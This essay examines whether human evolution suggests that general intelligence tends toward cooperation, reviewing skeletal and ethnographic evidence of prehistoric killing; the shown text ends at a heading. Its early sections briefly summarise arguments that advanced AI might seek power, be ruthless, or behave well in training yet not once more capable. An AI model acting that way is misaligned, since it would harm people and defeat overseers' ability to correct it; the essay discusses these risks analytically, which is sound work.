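# Does human evolution show that general intelligence tends toward cooperation?

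## The claim and the steps it depends on

Humans are the most capable general problem-solvers evolution has produced, and they cooperate with strangers on a scale that no other large animal matches. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think the two traits are connected. They argue that intelligence and cooperation grew together in human evolution, and perhaps in evolution generally, so advanced artificial agents should also be cooperative unless something goes wrong. Other writers hold that humans cooperate because particular pressures acted on a particular kind of ape, and that there is no reason to expect the same of a machine that never faced those pressures.

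The disagreement is hard to settle because only one species has reached human levels of general intelligence. Nobody can check whether another would also have become cooperative. Anthropologists also still argue over how violent human life was before farming. Researchers who study injuries on old bones rarely write about AI, and people who write about AI tend to mention prehistory only briefly.

### Intelligence, and cooperation among whom

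General intelligence here means the ability to reach goals across many kinds of task and setting, including new ones. A person who can learn chess, run a farm and talk a neighbour out of a quarrel has it. A chess program has only narrow intelligence, because it reaches one kind of goal in one setting. The definition doesn't specify what the goals are. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun also separate intelligence from goals, treating it as a means to ends that come from elsewhere. If we counted only humane minds as truly intelligent, it would be true by definition that all intelligent minds are humane, but we would have learned nothing about machines.

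Cooperation means accepting some loss or risk so that others gain, or so that everyone involved does. This definition describes behaviour, so the motive can be affection, fear of punishment or a calculation of the returns.

Any claim about cooperation also has to specify who is cooperating with whom. Members of one group cooperate when they share meat or mind each other's children. Separate groups cooperate when they trade, intermarry or keep a truce. Cooperation can also occur between sides so unequal in power that the weaker can neither deter nor punish the stronger. Writers often offer evidence for one of these kinds of cooperation as if it were evidence for another.

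People who cooperate closely within their own group can still be violent toward outsiders. *The prehistoric psychopath*, by John Halstead and Phil Thomson in Works in Progress, quotes the ethnographer Mervyn Meggitt on the Walbiri, an Aboriginal people of Australia, and their neighbours. The Walbiri traded with the Yanmadjari, shared ceremonies with them and often intermarried. They also sent war parties against the Warramunga, who raided them, and these parties killed men and carried off women. The members of a war party cooperate to a considerable degree, since they risk their lives for one another, but they do so in order to attack another group.

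Peace between groups therefore needs a separate explanation. In *Evolution of peace*, the anthropologist Luke Glowacki holds that only humans have lasting, mutually beneficial relationships between unrelated groups, and he asks what conditions make them possible. Relations between parties of unequal power are a different case. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example that humans could probably wipe out bees but have good reason to protect them because they pollinate crops. Bees benefit from this, but the benefit depends on their being useful and hard to replace. The essay concedes that many rainforest species, which people mostly ignore, have done much worse.

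The AI debate is mainly about systems far stronger than the people around them, whereas the evidence about foragers mainly concerns people of roughly equal strength, any of whom could kill any other with a spear or poisoned arrow.

### The four steps

Written out in full, the inference from human evolution to artificial agents runs as follows:

1. Prehistoric people were fairly peaceful, or at least fairly cooperative.
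2. Their behaviour reflected evolved dispositions.
3. General intelligence produced those dispositions.
4. The link between general intelligence and cooperation also holds for artificial agents.

Supporting the claim about prehistoric life requires evidence from most of the species' history, or from later people who lived in much the same way. It also requires a standard of comparison, because "fairly peaceful" means little without one. For example, Halstead and Thomson's estimate of the rate at which prehistoric hunter-gatherers killed each other is about a quarter of the one popularized by the psychologist Steven Pinker, but many times the present world average.

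A low rate of killing could still be due to circumstances. People who live thinly spread, own little and can walk away from a quarrel have few occasions for war, whatever their instincts. Halstead and Thomson report that early farmers were considerably more violent than the hunter-gatherers they replaced, and attribute much of the difference to stored food, dense settlement and rank. Farmers descended from foragers, and a few thousand years is little time for inborn temperament to change. Halstead and Thomson believe people have a natural aversion to violence, and they may be right, but a low rate of killing alone cannot establish it. That would also take evidence that the trait is inborn and some account of why natural selection favoured it.

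The step from disposition to intelligence gets the least attention, though the conclusion about AI depends on it most. Intelligence and cooperation could have evolved together without intelligence causing cooperation. Cooperation might have come earlier and made large brains a net advantage, or a shared cause, such as the need to raise slow-growing children, might have driven both. Halstead and Thomson argue that humans are fragile animals with formidable weapons, so an attack invites deadly revenge, and that this favoured people who shied away from violence. Their explanation is awkward for the claim that intelligence leads to cooperation, because the ability to plan and deceive is part of what makes humans so dangerous to each other.

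Comparisons with other species also raise doubts about the claim. According to Scientific American's *Humans Evolved to Be Friendly*, some other human species had brains as big as ours or bigger, and *Homo sapiens* outlasted them because of cooperation. If so, a large brain was not enough to produce the cooperation that mattered for survival. Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* treats human intelligence, large groups and compassion as having developed together, but adds that smarter mammals tend to live in smaller groups.

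Finally, the link between intelligence and cooperation has to carry over to machines, and whether it does depends on how it worked in humans. If intelligence leads to cooperation by itself, any sufficiently intelligent machine will cooperate. If it did so through kinship, bodily weakness and a reputation among equals, a machine needs those things or a working substitute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines* (Hot Air, 2014) that an AI could be far less like us than an intelligent alien would be. The alien would be a product of evolution, so we could guess that it cares about food, injury and offspring, and perhaps that it is loyal to its own group and resents free riders.

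Zador and LeCun draw an optimistic conclusion from the same difference between evolved and artificial minds. They argue that AI has no survival instinct or urge to dominate because it never went through natural selection. But by the same reasoning, a machine that didn't inherit the primate drive for rank didn't inherit primate sympathy either. Their argument may still be a good reason for calm, but it can't be combined with an appeal to the cooperative habits that evolution gave humans.

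The argument works only if all four steps are true, so strong evidence for one cannot make up for the failure of another. If each step has an 80 percent chance of being true given the steps before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. If three steps are certain and the other has a 10 percent chance, the chance that all four are true is 10 percent. If the doubtful step is the one about machines, more archaeological evidence of peaceful early humans will not raise that figure.

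If any step in the argument fails, human evolution would not be a reason to expect artificial agents to cooperate by default, meaning without a deliberate and successful effort to make them do so. That would not show that the agents will be hostile. Engineers might succeed in training them to cooperate, or the agents might find that cooperation benefits them.

### Versions in circulation

Few people argue in print for every step from peaceful foragers to friendly machines. The full argument is more often implied, and its steps appear in separate works. The psychologist Steve Taylor, in *Humans aren't inherently selfish*, rejects the picture of prehistoric life as a desperate struggle and concludes that humans are "hardwired to work together". Like Halstead and Thomson, he is writing about people, not AI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, writes about both. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary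 Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, he calls it a safe bet that tightly knit, egalitarian communities were the norm for most of prehistory, but his optimism about AI rests on other grounds.

*Morality as Cooperation Part I*, an essay on AI and game theory, comes closer to connecting human evolution with general intelligence. It describes human society, from small bands of hunter-gatherers to modern nations, as the one natural example of agents who cooperate without sharing all their goals. It also grants that conflict, crime and war have been constant throughout history, so its argument requires only that foragers managed to cooperate despite their quarrels, not that they were peaceful.

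Agüera y Arcas argues mainly from symbiosis, the close association of different organisms. He says that simpler living things have repeatedly joined into larger ones, as single cells did in the first animals, and that AI continues the series. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues similarly argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that natural selection is very likely to produce cooperation between species. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, an essay by an independent writer, makes the broader claim that cooperation has been the default across billions of years of biology. These arguments rely little on human prehistory. Their biological examples don't depend on intelligence either, since the cells that merged into larger cells had none. The arguments instead require a reason to think that AI systems and people have the kind of relationship that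 leads organisms to merge or trade benefits.

Other arguments hold that smarter minds are kinder. fchaubard, in *Golden Rule and AGI*, suggests that intelligence and empathy perhaps evolve together, and that smarter beings discover cooperation because it is the best policy. The AI writer J. Storrs Hall, in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, argues that lying and stealing help an agent only in the short run, and that a more intelligent agent is more likely to see this. He also warns that large differences in ability among AIs could remove the pressure to return favours. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), argues more carefully that education has improved people's goals as well as their skill at reaching them, so a brilliant mind with a monstrous aim is possible but would take some effort to produce. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence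 Necessarily Moral?* (2024), explains that the connection looks plausible because a better reasoner and learner should also be better at moral reasoning. But the argument also requires that the agent care about the results of that reasoning, which being good at it doesn't guarantee.

The idea that smarter is kinder is hard to reconcile with the appeal to peaceful foragers, because the two rely on opposite pictures of the past. In the preface to his book *Beyond AI*, which Foresight Institute's *Evolving altruism* reprints in part, Hall writes that the more enlightened parts of society kill at a rate orders of magnitude below that of "our foraging ancestors". His account of moral progress depends on those ancestors having been violent. If they were peaceful, there was much less progress for growing knowledge to explain.

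The opposing position is that human cooperation arose from special circumstances that need not recur. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine* that altruism and cooperation evolve only under specific conditions. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that humans have social instincts, inborn motives such as sympathy and shame, because evolution specifically selected for them. He expects an AI that searches for whatever actions best achieve its aims to be ruthless unless its programmers do something comparable, which he thinks nobody yet knows how to do. He does not apply this argument to systems that get their abilities by imitating people. Nate Soares, speaking on the podcast Clearer Thinking, also reasons from human evolution, but he concludes that good behaviour during training need not last once a system becomes more capable.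 Much of this opposition relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as survival, resources and power.

### Dates and labels

*Homo sapiens* appeared roughly 300,000 years ago. Farming began early in the Holocene, the present warm period that started 11,700 years ago, first in a few regions and then over much of the world. For about 290,000 years before that, everyone lived by hunting and gathering. Many were probably nomadic foragers, who moved from place to place, stored little food and had no formal rank. "Prehistoric" also includes everyone else who lived before written records, even farmers in fortified villages. A massacre of farmers 7,000 years ago is therefore prehistoric, but it is weak evidence about life before farming. Most of the surviving evidence is from late in the species' history, and nearly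 all the skeletons in Halstead and Thomson's collection come from the last twentieth of it.

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that life without government was a war of all against all, and "solitary, poore, nasty, brutish, and short". Jean-Jacques Rousseau replied in his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755) that early humans had been mild, and that property and settled society had corrupted them. Neither had archaeological evidence. Scholars now use "Hobbesian" for the view that prehistoric life was very violent and "Rousseauian" for the view that it was largely peaceful.

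Hobbes blamed much of human violence on the situation. Where no authority keeps the peace, even people who would rather live quietly have reason to strike first, because they cannot be sure that their neighbours won't. This matters for the step about dispositions, since a Hobbesian can accept that humans have kindly instincts and still expect a good deal of killing.

War is lethal violence that one group organises against another, while homicide is killing between individuals. Homicide is mostly evidence against cooperation within groups, and war is mostly evidence against cooperation between them. A people can have many murders and no wars, and Halstead and Thomson think that most violent deaths among prehistoric hunter-gatherers were homicides. The two can be hard to separate, because a murder can lead to revenge between families or bands. Skeletal evidence can also be ambiguous, since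 an arrowhead lodged in a spine may have come from a raid or from a personal quarrel.

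## What skeletons show about prehistoric killing

An arrowhead lodged in a spine is about the clearest evidence of violence an archaeologist can find. Most injuries are harder to interpret, because bones also break in falls, under the weight of soil, when carnivores chew them, and in museum storage. Researchers have to judge which breaks other people caused before they can count a skeleton as evidence for or against a violent past. The claim that prehistoric people were fairly peaceful depends on many such judgments.

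### Reading an injury

Researchers first need to establish when a bone broke. Living bone repairs itself, so a callus of new bone around a fracture shows that the person survived the injury for some time. A break with no healing could have happened around the time of death or long afterward. As Walker (2001) explains in *A Bioarchaeological Perspective on the History of Violence*, fresh bone is slightly plastic and tends to split at a slant. Old bone has lost its collagen and snaps at right angles to the surface. A late break also tends to expose a paler surface than the soil-stained bone around it.

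Specialists call injuries from around the time of death "perimortem". Bone stays fresh for a while after death, so a fatal blow and rough treatment of the corpse can look the same.

The next problem is to tell violence from accident. A stone point embedded in bone is nearly conclusive, though hunters sometimes hit each other by accident. For skull injuries, specialists look at position. Falls tend to produce long, straight fractures around the widest part of the head, about where a hat brim would sit. Blows more often leave dents higher up, on the forehead, and on the left side, since most attackers are right-handed and face their victims. A break in the shaft of the ulna, one of the two forearm bones, suggests that someone raised an arm to protect the head, but a bad fall can also cause one. Walker therefore recommends looking at whole populations, because accidents are a less likely explanation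 when many people in a community have the same break.

A skull from Sima de los Huesos, a pit in northern Spain, shows how much work it can take to tell whether one person was killed. At least 28 people of the Neanderthal lineage ended up in the pit about 430,000 years ago. The skull, Cranium 17, is in 52 pieces. Sala, Arsuaga and colleagues (2015), in *Lethal Interpersonal Violence in the Middle Pleistocene*, found that most of its breaks are jagged and meet the surface at 90 to 100 degrees on average, as expected in dry bone. But two holes in the forehead have smooth edges that slant at less than 40 degrees on average, and neither had begun to heal.

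The team then marked ten points around each hole on a computer model and laid one outline over the other. The outlines matched almost exactly, down to a small notch, although the two blows had come from different directions, so the same object probably made both holes. The 13-metre drop into the pit is therefore a poor explanation, because a falling body is unlikely to hit the same stone twice. A hunting accident is also unlikely to have caused two such matching injuries.

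Researchers have sometimes seen violence in skeletons where there was none, and have sometimes missed it. Raymond Dart, who studied early human relatives in Africa, described them as habitual killers. Walker reports that most specialists now think Dart mistook carnivore damage and late breakage for fatal blows. Earlier descriptions of the Cioclovina skull from Romania, which is about 33,000 years old, attributed its two large fractures to damage in the ground. In *State of the art forensic techniques reveal evidence of interpersonal violence*, Kranioti, Grigorescu and Harvati (2019) compared the fractures with breaks in synthetic bone and concluded that they came from blows.

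### Wounds that miss the bone

Many fatal wounds leave no mark on the skeleton. Milner (2005), in *Nineteenth-century arrow wounds and perceptions of prehistoric warfare*, studied records of 191 people hit by arrows during the Indian Wars in the American West, most of them soldiers whom army surgeons had treated or examined. Only about one arrow in three damaged bone. As many as half of the wounded lived for months or years afterwards.

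If 3 percent of the skeletons in a cemetery show lethal injuries, and one lethal attack in three marks bone, then archaeologists would miss two victims for every one they recognise. The violent death share, the percentage of all deaths that other people cause, would be 3 ÷ ⅓, or 9 percent. In a band of 30 people with about one death a year, that is one killing every 11 years instead of one every 33.

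The right correction depends on the weapons used, and archaeologists often don't know what those were. Milner's figure is for single arrows, and some people were hit by several, so it would be wrong to triple the count for every cemetery. If each arrow has an independent one-in-three chance of hitting bone, three arrows have about a 70 percent chance of marking the skeleton (1 − (⅔)³), and five have about an 87 percent chance. A club blow to the head that is hard enough to kill will often break the skull. Among victims of fatal assaults today, 68 percent have some skeletal injury, according to *Bioarchaeology and evidence of violence from a precolonial later stone age communal burial*, a study of a grave in South Africa. Correcting with that figure raises 3 percent to only about 4.4 percent.

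Attention produces the opposite bias, because mass graves attract more excavators, journalists and citations than most cemeteries of people who died of fever. *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* reports that across 2,363 individuals from six regions of Neolithic Europe, about 11 percent on average had a skull injury and about 3 percent had a lethal one. At the sites of mass violence, around half of the victims have injuries. Estimating the general level of violence from the famous sites would therefore give a figure several times too high.

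There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out. Wounds that leave no mark on bone lower the count at every site, while the attention drawn by dramatic finds affects which sites are counted.

### The oldest cases

Sima de los Huesos has the oldest clear evidence of a killing, but specialists disagree about how many others in the pit died violently. Sala, Pantoja-Pérez and colleagues (2016), in *The Sima de los Huesos Crania*, found perimortem injuries on eight of 17 skulls and could confirm violence for one. *Bioengineering approaches to dynamic impact analysis* (2026) reports nine individuals with injuries "consistent with" violence, which is a much weaker standard. The one confirmed victim is 4 percent of the 28 people in the pit, and nine victims would be 32 percent.

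Another early case is Qafzeh 25, a *Homo sapiens* man from a cave in Israel who lived between 92,000 and 145,000 years ago. *A taphonomic reassessment of Qafzeh 25* (Pantoja-Pérez, Martín-Francés and colleagues, 2026) describes a straight cut across the left side of his lower jaw and one of his teeth, and attributes it to a sharp object. The bone had begun to heal, so he survived, and this is evidence of a wounding rather than a killing. CENIEH, the Spanish research centre that led the work, says in *New clues to health, violence and funerary behaviour in early 'Homo sapiens'* that violence is the most likely cause but does not rule out an accident. Live Science's *100,000 years ago, one of the earliest Homo sapiens* quotes the researchers' argument that blows from right-handed attackers tend to land on the left. With only one wound, this is weak evidence of violence, since about half of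 all accidents might be expected to hit the left side too.

In *Evidence for funerary behaviour and lethal trauma in a new Neanderthal individual* (October 2026), Pomeroy, Hunt and colleagues reported a probable fatal wound in Shanidar A, a Neanderthal from Shanidar Cave in Iraqi Kurdistan who died 70,000 to 75,000 years ago. A round hole about 15 millimetres wide goes through the left shoulder blade, with chips of bone just behind it. The researchers think the best explanation is a spear, probably wooden, that entered from the front and passed through the chest. They don't think anyone can know whether it was a hunting accident or an attack.

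Shanidar A also shows how little of a body may be left. A flash flood seems to have carried off most of the skeleton, leaving only a hand, parts of three ribs, the shoulder blade and six teeth. If the flood had taken the shoulder blade too, Shanidar A would have been recorded as a Neanderthal without a fatal injury.

These cases show that people and their close relatives sometimes hurt each other, and killed at least once, long before farming. They are too few and too scattered to show how often this happened.

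### Jebel Sahaba and Nataruk

Estimating rates of killing requires cemeteries, and the most famous early one is Jebel Sahaba, in the Nile valley in northern Sudan, which is at least 13,400 years old. The archaeologist Fred Wendorf excavated it in the 1960s, and writers have treated it since then as the first evidence of war. Figures for the percentage of its dead who were victims of violence vary a lot, largely because people count different things.

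The best figures come from Crevecoeur, Dias-Meirinho and colleagues (2021), in *New insights on interpersonal violence in the Late Pleistocene*, who re-examined the bones under a microscope and found over 100 lesions that earlier researchers had missed. Of the 61 people studied, 41 (67 percent) had a lesion of some kind, and 38 (62 percent) had identifiable trauma, healed or unhealed. Only 16 (26 percent) had unhealed trauma, and they are the most likely to have died of their wounds. The figure rises to 54 percent if one adds people who had stone points or flakes lying where their flesh had been, and to close to 64 percent if one also adds people who shared a grave with a victim.

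The 62 percent figure includes wounds that healed and some that may have been accidents, so it isn't the share of people who died violently. One skeleton, probably a woman's, had an old break in the forearm and another in the collarbone, perhaps from a bad fall. But it also had a stone flake in the hip bone and 21 pieces of worked stone in or around it. It's hard to believe that all those pieces were grave gifts, so 26 percent is probably too low. The 54 percent figure depends on counting loose stones as weapons, and almost half of the weapon parts are plain flakes that excavators would have overlooked anywhere else. Crevecoeur and colleagues consider it beyond dispute that they were used as weapons, and their positions in the bodies do make that the natural interpretation.

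Researchers also disagree about what happened there. If one battle or massacre had filled the cemetery, the dead should include an unusual number of teenagers and young adults, who seldom die otherwise. They don't, and the numbers of men and women are nearly equal. One victim was a child of about four with projectile wounds to the head. Ten people had both healed and unhealed trauma, so they had been injured, and perhaps attacked, more than once. Later burials had also disturbed earlier ones. Crevecoeur and colleagues conclude that the community suffered repeated raids or ambushes.

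The researchers can't exclude the possibility that people reserved the Jebel Sahaba cemetery for victims of violence. In that case, the percentage would be very weak evidence about everyone else. At the nearby cemetery of Wadi Halfa, only eight people, or 22 percent, had injuries. The researchers still think that Jebel Sahaba reflects violence in the wider region, partly because healed defensive fractures of the forearm are about equally common at both sites. But that comparison rests on three cases at one site and six at the other. They also describe the people as semi-sedentary and think that drastic climate changes had brought groups into conflict. Jebel Sahaba is evidence about hunter-gatherers under pressure in a narrow strip of habitable land, and only indirectly about nomadic foragers with room to move away.

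The evidence from Nataruk, a site about 10,000 years old west of Lake Turkana in Kenya, is even more contested. Mirazón Lahr and colleagues (2016), in *Inter-group violence among early Holocene hunter-gatherers of West Turkana, Kenya*, reported the remains of at least 27 people beside an ancient lagoon. Twelve skeletons were largely in one piece, and the team concluded that ten of these people had died violently and that nobody had buried them. Stojanowski and colleagues replied that year, in *Contesting the massacre at Nataruk*, that sediment pressure could have crushed the skulls and that the positions of the bodies were compatible with burial. The original team stood by its diagnosis.

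Sediment can crack a skull, as the critics argue, but it doesn't easily explain the small obsidian blade excavators found stuck in one man's head. Crevecoeur and colleagues point out that the adults at Nataruk had no healed injuries, unlike those at Jebel Sahaba. That would fit a single attack on people who hadn't been living with constant raids. So someone at Nataruk was probably shot, but it's still uncertain whether ten people died in a massacre.

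### Two long series

Studies that count every available skeleton from a region are less likely to be skewed by dramatic sites. *Violence in the prehistoric period of Japan* (Nakao and colleagues, 2016) compiles records of 2,582 skeletons from the Jomon period, roughly 13,000 to 800 BC, when people in Japan lived mainly by hunting, fishing and gathering. Only 23 had signs of violence, which is 1.8 percent of the adults, or 0.9 percent of everyone. Even if the skeletons of two victims in three showed no trace of violence, the share among adults would be about 5.4 percent. This is low, considering that many Jomon people lived in settled villages and that settled foragers elsewhere were often quite violent.

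The second series is from the coast of the Atacama Desert in northern Chile, where people lived by fishing, hunting and gathering for 10,000 years. *Violence in fishing, hunting, and gathering societies of the Atacama Desert coast* (Standen, Santoro and colleagues, 2023) covers 288 adults from 20 burial sites.

| Period | Adults | With violent injuries | With lethal injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archaic (10,000–4,000 years ago) | 136 | 34 (25%) | 3 (2.2%) |
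| Formative (3,000–1,500 years ago) | 82 | 17 (21%) | 6 (7.3%) |
| Late Intermediate (about AD 1000–1450) | 70 | 10 (14%) | 4 (5.7%) |

Standen and colleagues conclude that violence stayed about the same throughout but became more lethal in the Formative period, when trade by llama caravan increased and some people in the nearby valleys took up gardening. The rise in lethality is a difference between three deaths and six, and with numbers this small I expect neither trend to be secure.

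Only four of the adults are more than 8,000 years old, so the series offers even less evidence about the earliest period. The researchers also left out two Archaic people with probable fatal skull fractures because the evidence wasn't strong enough. Including them would raise the Archaic figure from 2.2 to 3.7 percent.

The desert preserved skin and flesh on about a fifth of the bodies, which gives researchers a rare chance to see wounds that leave no mark on bone. Two of the three Archaic killings left evidence only in soft tissue. One man had a whole harpoon head inside his chest, and another had puncture wounds the width of a harpoon. With only their bones left, archaeologists might have mistaken the first man's harpoon for a grave gift, and the second man would have looked uninjured. Most of the other bodies had no soft tissue left, so the true number of killings was probably higher.

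Standen and colleagues also measured strontium isotopes in the teeth and bones of 108 people. These isotopes vary with diet and local geology, so they give an idea of where a person lived. About 95 percent of the people had a coastal signature, and the researchers infer that the fighting was between local groups. That's plausible, but the isotopes come only from the people in the graves, so they can show that the injured were locals but not who injured them.

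Hunter-gatherers in both Chile and Japan lived for thousands of years without large states, yet their records differ a good deal. Thorpe (2003), in *Anthropology, archaeology, and the origin of warfare*, found enormous regional variation in the early European evidence too, and used it to argue against universal theories of war.

### The dispute over site lists

The archaeologist Lawrence Keeley shaped the modern debate with *War Before Civilization* (1996). He argued that his colleagues had "pacified the past" by explaining away fortifications, weapons and wounds, and he listed sites where a large share of the dead had been killed. Steven Pinker used a longer list in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Across its 21 archaeological entries, the share of the dead who had been killed ranges from zero to 60 percent and averages about 15 percent.

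In *Pinker's List* (2013), the anthropologist Brian Ferguson examined these entries and concluded that they were a selection of unusually violent cases. Some have only one violent death, which is weak evidence of war but can still produce a high percentage in a small cemetery. One Danish cemetery seems to appear twice under different names. The highest figure comes from Crow Creek in South Dakota, where village farmers were massacred in the fourteenth century AD, so it has little bearing on life before farming.

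Averaging makes the problem worse because Pinker's figure weights every entry equally. The three series described above illustrate the effect if we use 23 of 1,269 adults for Japan and 13 of 288 for Chile.

| Series included | Average of the percentages | All skeletons pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Japan and Chile | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| With Jebel Sahaba, unhealed trauma only (16 of 61) | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| With Jebel Sahaba, loose stone points included (33 of 61) | 20.1% | 4.3% |

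Fewer than 4 percent of these skeletons come from Jebel Sahaba, but including the site more than triples the simple average, and multiplies it by six on the broader count. Pooling the skeletons reduces the site's influence, but Japan then dominates the result. Neither method gives an estimate for prehistory as a whole unless the sites are a fair sample of it, and they weren't selected for that purpose.

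Keeley's side can reasonably reply that low percentages of wounded skeletons don't mean peace. Because many wounds miss the bone, Milner thinks warfare had a perceptible effect on people's lives even where only a few percent of skeletons have war wounds. Some archaeologists had argued that fighting must have been rare in such places. Walker reviewed the skeletal evidence more broadly and found no kind of society or environment that had stayed free of violence between people for long. These findings are a good answer to anyone who thinks prehistory was nearly free of killing, but they don't justify the 15 percent average, because missing evidence of wounds is no reason to choose the sites where the most wounds are visible.

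### How much the missing evidence can show

In *The Prehistory of Warfare* (2013), Jonathan Haas and Matthew Piscitelli tried to avoid selection bias by surveying all the published human remains more than 10,000 years old, over 2,900 skeletons from more than 400 sites. Apart from Jebel Sahaba, they found four skeletons with signs of violence, and thought homicide explained these better than war did. They concluded that there is no good evidence of war for most of the human past.

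Four in 2,900 is about 0.14 percent, but the true share of violent deaths could be much higher, because many of these "skeletons" are just a jaw, a few teeth or part of a limb. If the true share was 5 percent, one killing in three marked bone, and the marked piece survived in recognisable condition one time in ten, we would expect to see about five victims (2,900 × 0.05 × ⅓ × 0.1). The one-in-ten figure is a guess, but not an absurd one for remains like Shanidar A's. If every skeleton were complete and one killing in three still marked bone, four cases would point to a share of about 0.4 percent. The count is therefore compatible with either a rather violent past or a very peaceful one.

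Small samples of good skeletons have a similar weakness. If 5 percent of the people in some region and period had lethal marks on their bones, a sample of 60 fairly complete skeletons would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of including none of them (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). Finding no lethal marks in such a sample therefore doesn't comfortably rule out a figure a little below 5 percent. If two killings in three leave no mark, it doesn't rule out a violent death share of nearly 15 percent either.

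War is harder to detect than killing in general. A raid may kill several people in one day, but isolated skeletons separated by thousands of years will rarely include two victims of the same raid. Men who died in enemy territory may never have been buried. Even when archaeologists find a victim, a single skeleton with a spear wound will look like the result of a homicide or a hunting accident.

Cemeteries make repeated attacks much easier to recognise, but they become common only near the end of the Pleistocene. Jebel Sahaba is the oldest known in the Nile valley. The injuries on its skeletons could mean that raiding began there as people settled down and competed for the river, or that raiding was already old and this cemetery preserves its first clear traces. We have too few earlier bones from the region to tell which.

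## What records of recent hunter-gatherers show

Because early skeletons are so scarce, researchers also rely on written accounts of people who lived by hunting and gathering in the last few centuries. An anthropologist who lives with foragers can ask who killed whom and why, which is rarely clear from bones, and can see how groups get along when they aren't fighting. But these accounts are evidence about prehistory only if recent foragers lived much as early ones did.

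### Recent foragers as stand-ins

Many recent foragers were nomadic, as most prehistoric people probably were. But *Violence Before Agriculture*, the full study behind Thomson and Halstead's Works in Progress article, lists many differences between the two groups. Farmers had taken most of the best land, which left recent foragers with places like deserts and rainforests. Nearly all of them had dealt with farmers or states by the time anyone studied them, often for centuries. Many had bows, which people invented fairly late in prehistory. Recent foragers also lived in the warm, stable Holocene, while humans spent most of their history in a colder climate that changed more abruptly.

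It's hard to say whether these differences made recent foragers more or less violent than early ones. People who live thinly spread over poor land have fewer neighbours to fight, and powerful neighbours can discourage fighting. Glowacki (2024), in *The controversial origins of war and peace*, gives the example of the Semai of Malaysia, who are famous for being peaceful but seem to have feared the stronger peoples around them. But settlers with guns caused killings of a kind that had not existed in prehistory.

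### Which societies to count

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm tried to deal with these problems by selecting the societies most like those of the late Pleistocene. He started with a list of 339 foraging societies and removed those whose way of life depended on something that didn't exist then. That excluded the mounted hunters of the American plains, Cree trappers who sold furs to trading posts, and African Pygmies who traded meat for farmers' grain. He also excluded settled foragers with social ranks, such as the Kwakiutl of the Pacific Northwest.

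Boehm chose 49 of the more than 150 societies that remained, aiming for a spread of regions and preferring those that anthropologists had described thoroughly and soon after contact. Nearly half of the 49 are from the Arctic, although *Homo sapiens* has lived in very cold places for only about the last 30,000 years.

Thomson and Halstead found figures on killing for only eight of Boehm's societies. The median violent death rate among those eight is 124 per 100,000 people per year, or about 4 percent of deaths at a typical forager death rate. In Pinker's list of recent hunter-gatherers, taken from the economist Samuel Bowles, war alone accounts for an average of 14 percent of deaths. Only three of the societies on that list are also on Boehm's.

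The Ache of Paraguay are on Pinker's list but not on Boehm's. *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers* (Gurven and Kaplan 2007) gives causes of death for 382 Ache from when they still lived in the forest. War killed 33.5 percent of them and homicide another 22 percent. Outsiders, whom Works in Progress describes as loggers with guns, caused most of the war deaths. It makes sense to leave these deaths out, since prehistoric foragers never met loggers, but the 22 percent who died by homicide would still be well above Pinker's average. Many of the homicide victims were infants and children, some of whom the Ache killed as part of funeral rites.

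Excluding settled foragers may matter even more, because Thomson and Halstead know of none without war. The anthropologist Paul Roscoe objects that early foragers could live on the rich land that farmers later took, and so may have formed denser, more settled communities. The foragers he studied in the wetlands of New Guinea lived at more than six times the average density of nomadic foragers and seem to have been much more violent. Helbling argues in *War and peace among the Australian Aborigines* that settled fishing peoples have more in common with farmers than with mobile hunters.

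Thomson and Halstead agree with Boehm because archaeologists have found little sign of settled foragers before about 40,000 years ago. They're probably right about most of prehistory, but rising seas have covered many of the coasts where settled foragers were most likely to live.

### Fry and Söderberg's count

In *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, Fry and Söderberg (2013) wanted to avoid both hand-picked societies and arguments over the word "war". They used other researchers' ratings to select 21 mobile foraging societies from a standard sample of the world's cultures, then recorded every killing or group of killings reported in the main early ethnographies of each society. They found 148 of these lethal events. The Tiwi of northern Australia had 69 of them, and three societies had none.

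For 135 of the events, the ethnographies make clear how many killers and victims there were. In 55 percent, one person killed one other. Several people killed a single victim in 23 percent, and several people killed more than one in 22 percent. Ten of the 21 societies had no event with more than one killer. The reasons varied:

| Reason | Tiwi | Other 20 societies | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal disputes | 24 | 50 | 74 (50%) |
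| Feuds between families | 0 | 6 | 6 (4%) |
| Executions within the group | 0 | 3 | 3 (2%) |
| Executions of outsiders | 4 | 3 | 7 (5%) |
| Disputes between groups | 38 | 12 | 50 (34%) |
| Accidents | 3 | 3 | 6 (4%) |
| Cannibalism during starvation | 0 | 2 | 2 (1%) |

The personal disputes include 17 cases of revenge on a particular killer, 14 fights over a woman and nine husbands who killed their wives. Only two of the 148 events were about borders or resources. Fry and Söderberg concluded that most were homicides, a few were feuds and a minority were acts of war. They think mobile foragers are poorly suited to war, partly because nobody can order others to fight and many people have relatives in other bands.

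But their percentages are of events, not deaths, which makes group violence look less important than it was. A raid that killed ten people counts once, the same as a stabbing that killed one. Twenty-nine events had more than one killer and more than one victim. If each had only two victims, the minimum, one-on-one killings would account for 45 percent of the deaths. If they averaged five victims, the figure would be 29 percent.

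Leaving out the Tiwi also changes the result, reducing disputes between groups from 34 percent of the events to 15 percent. Fry and Söderberg call the Tiwi atypical, but as Glowacki points out, the study doesn't account for how many people or years each ethnography covers. The Tiwi may have killed each other unusually often, or their ethnographers may just have recorded more of the killings.

### Wars without a body count

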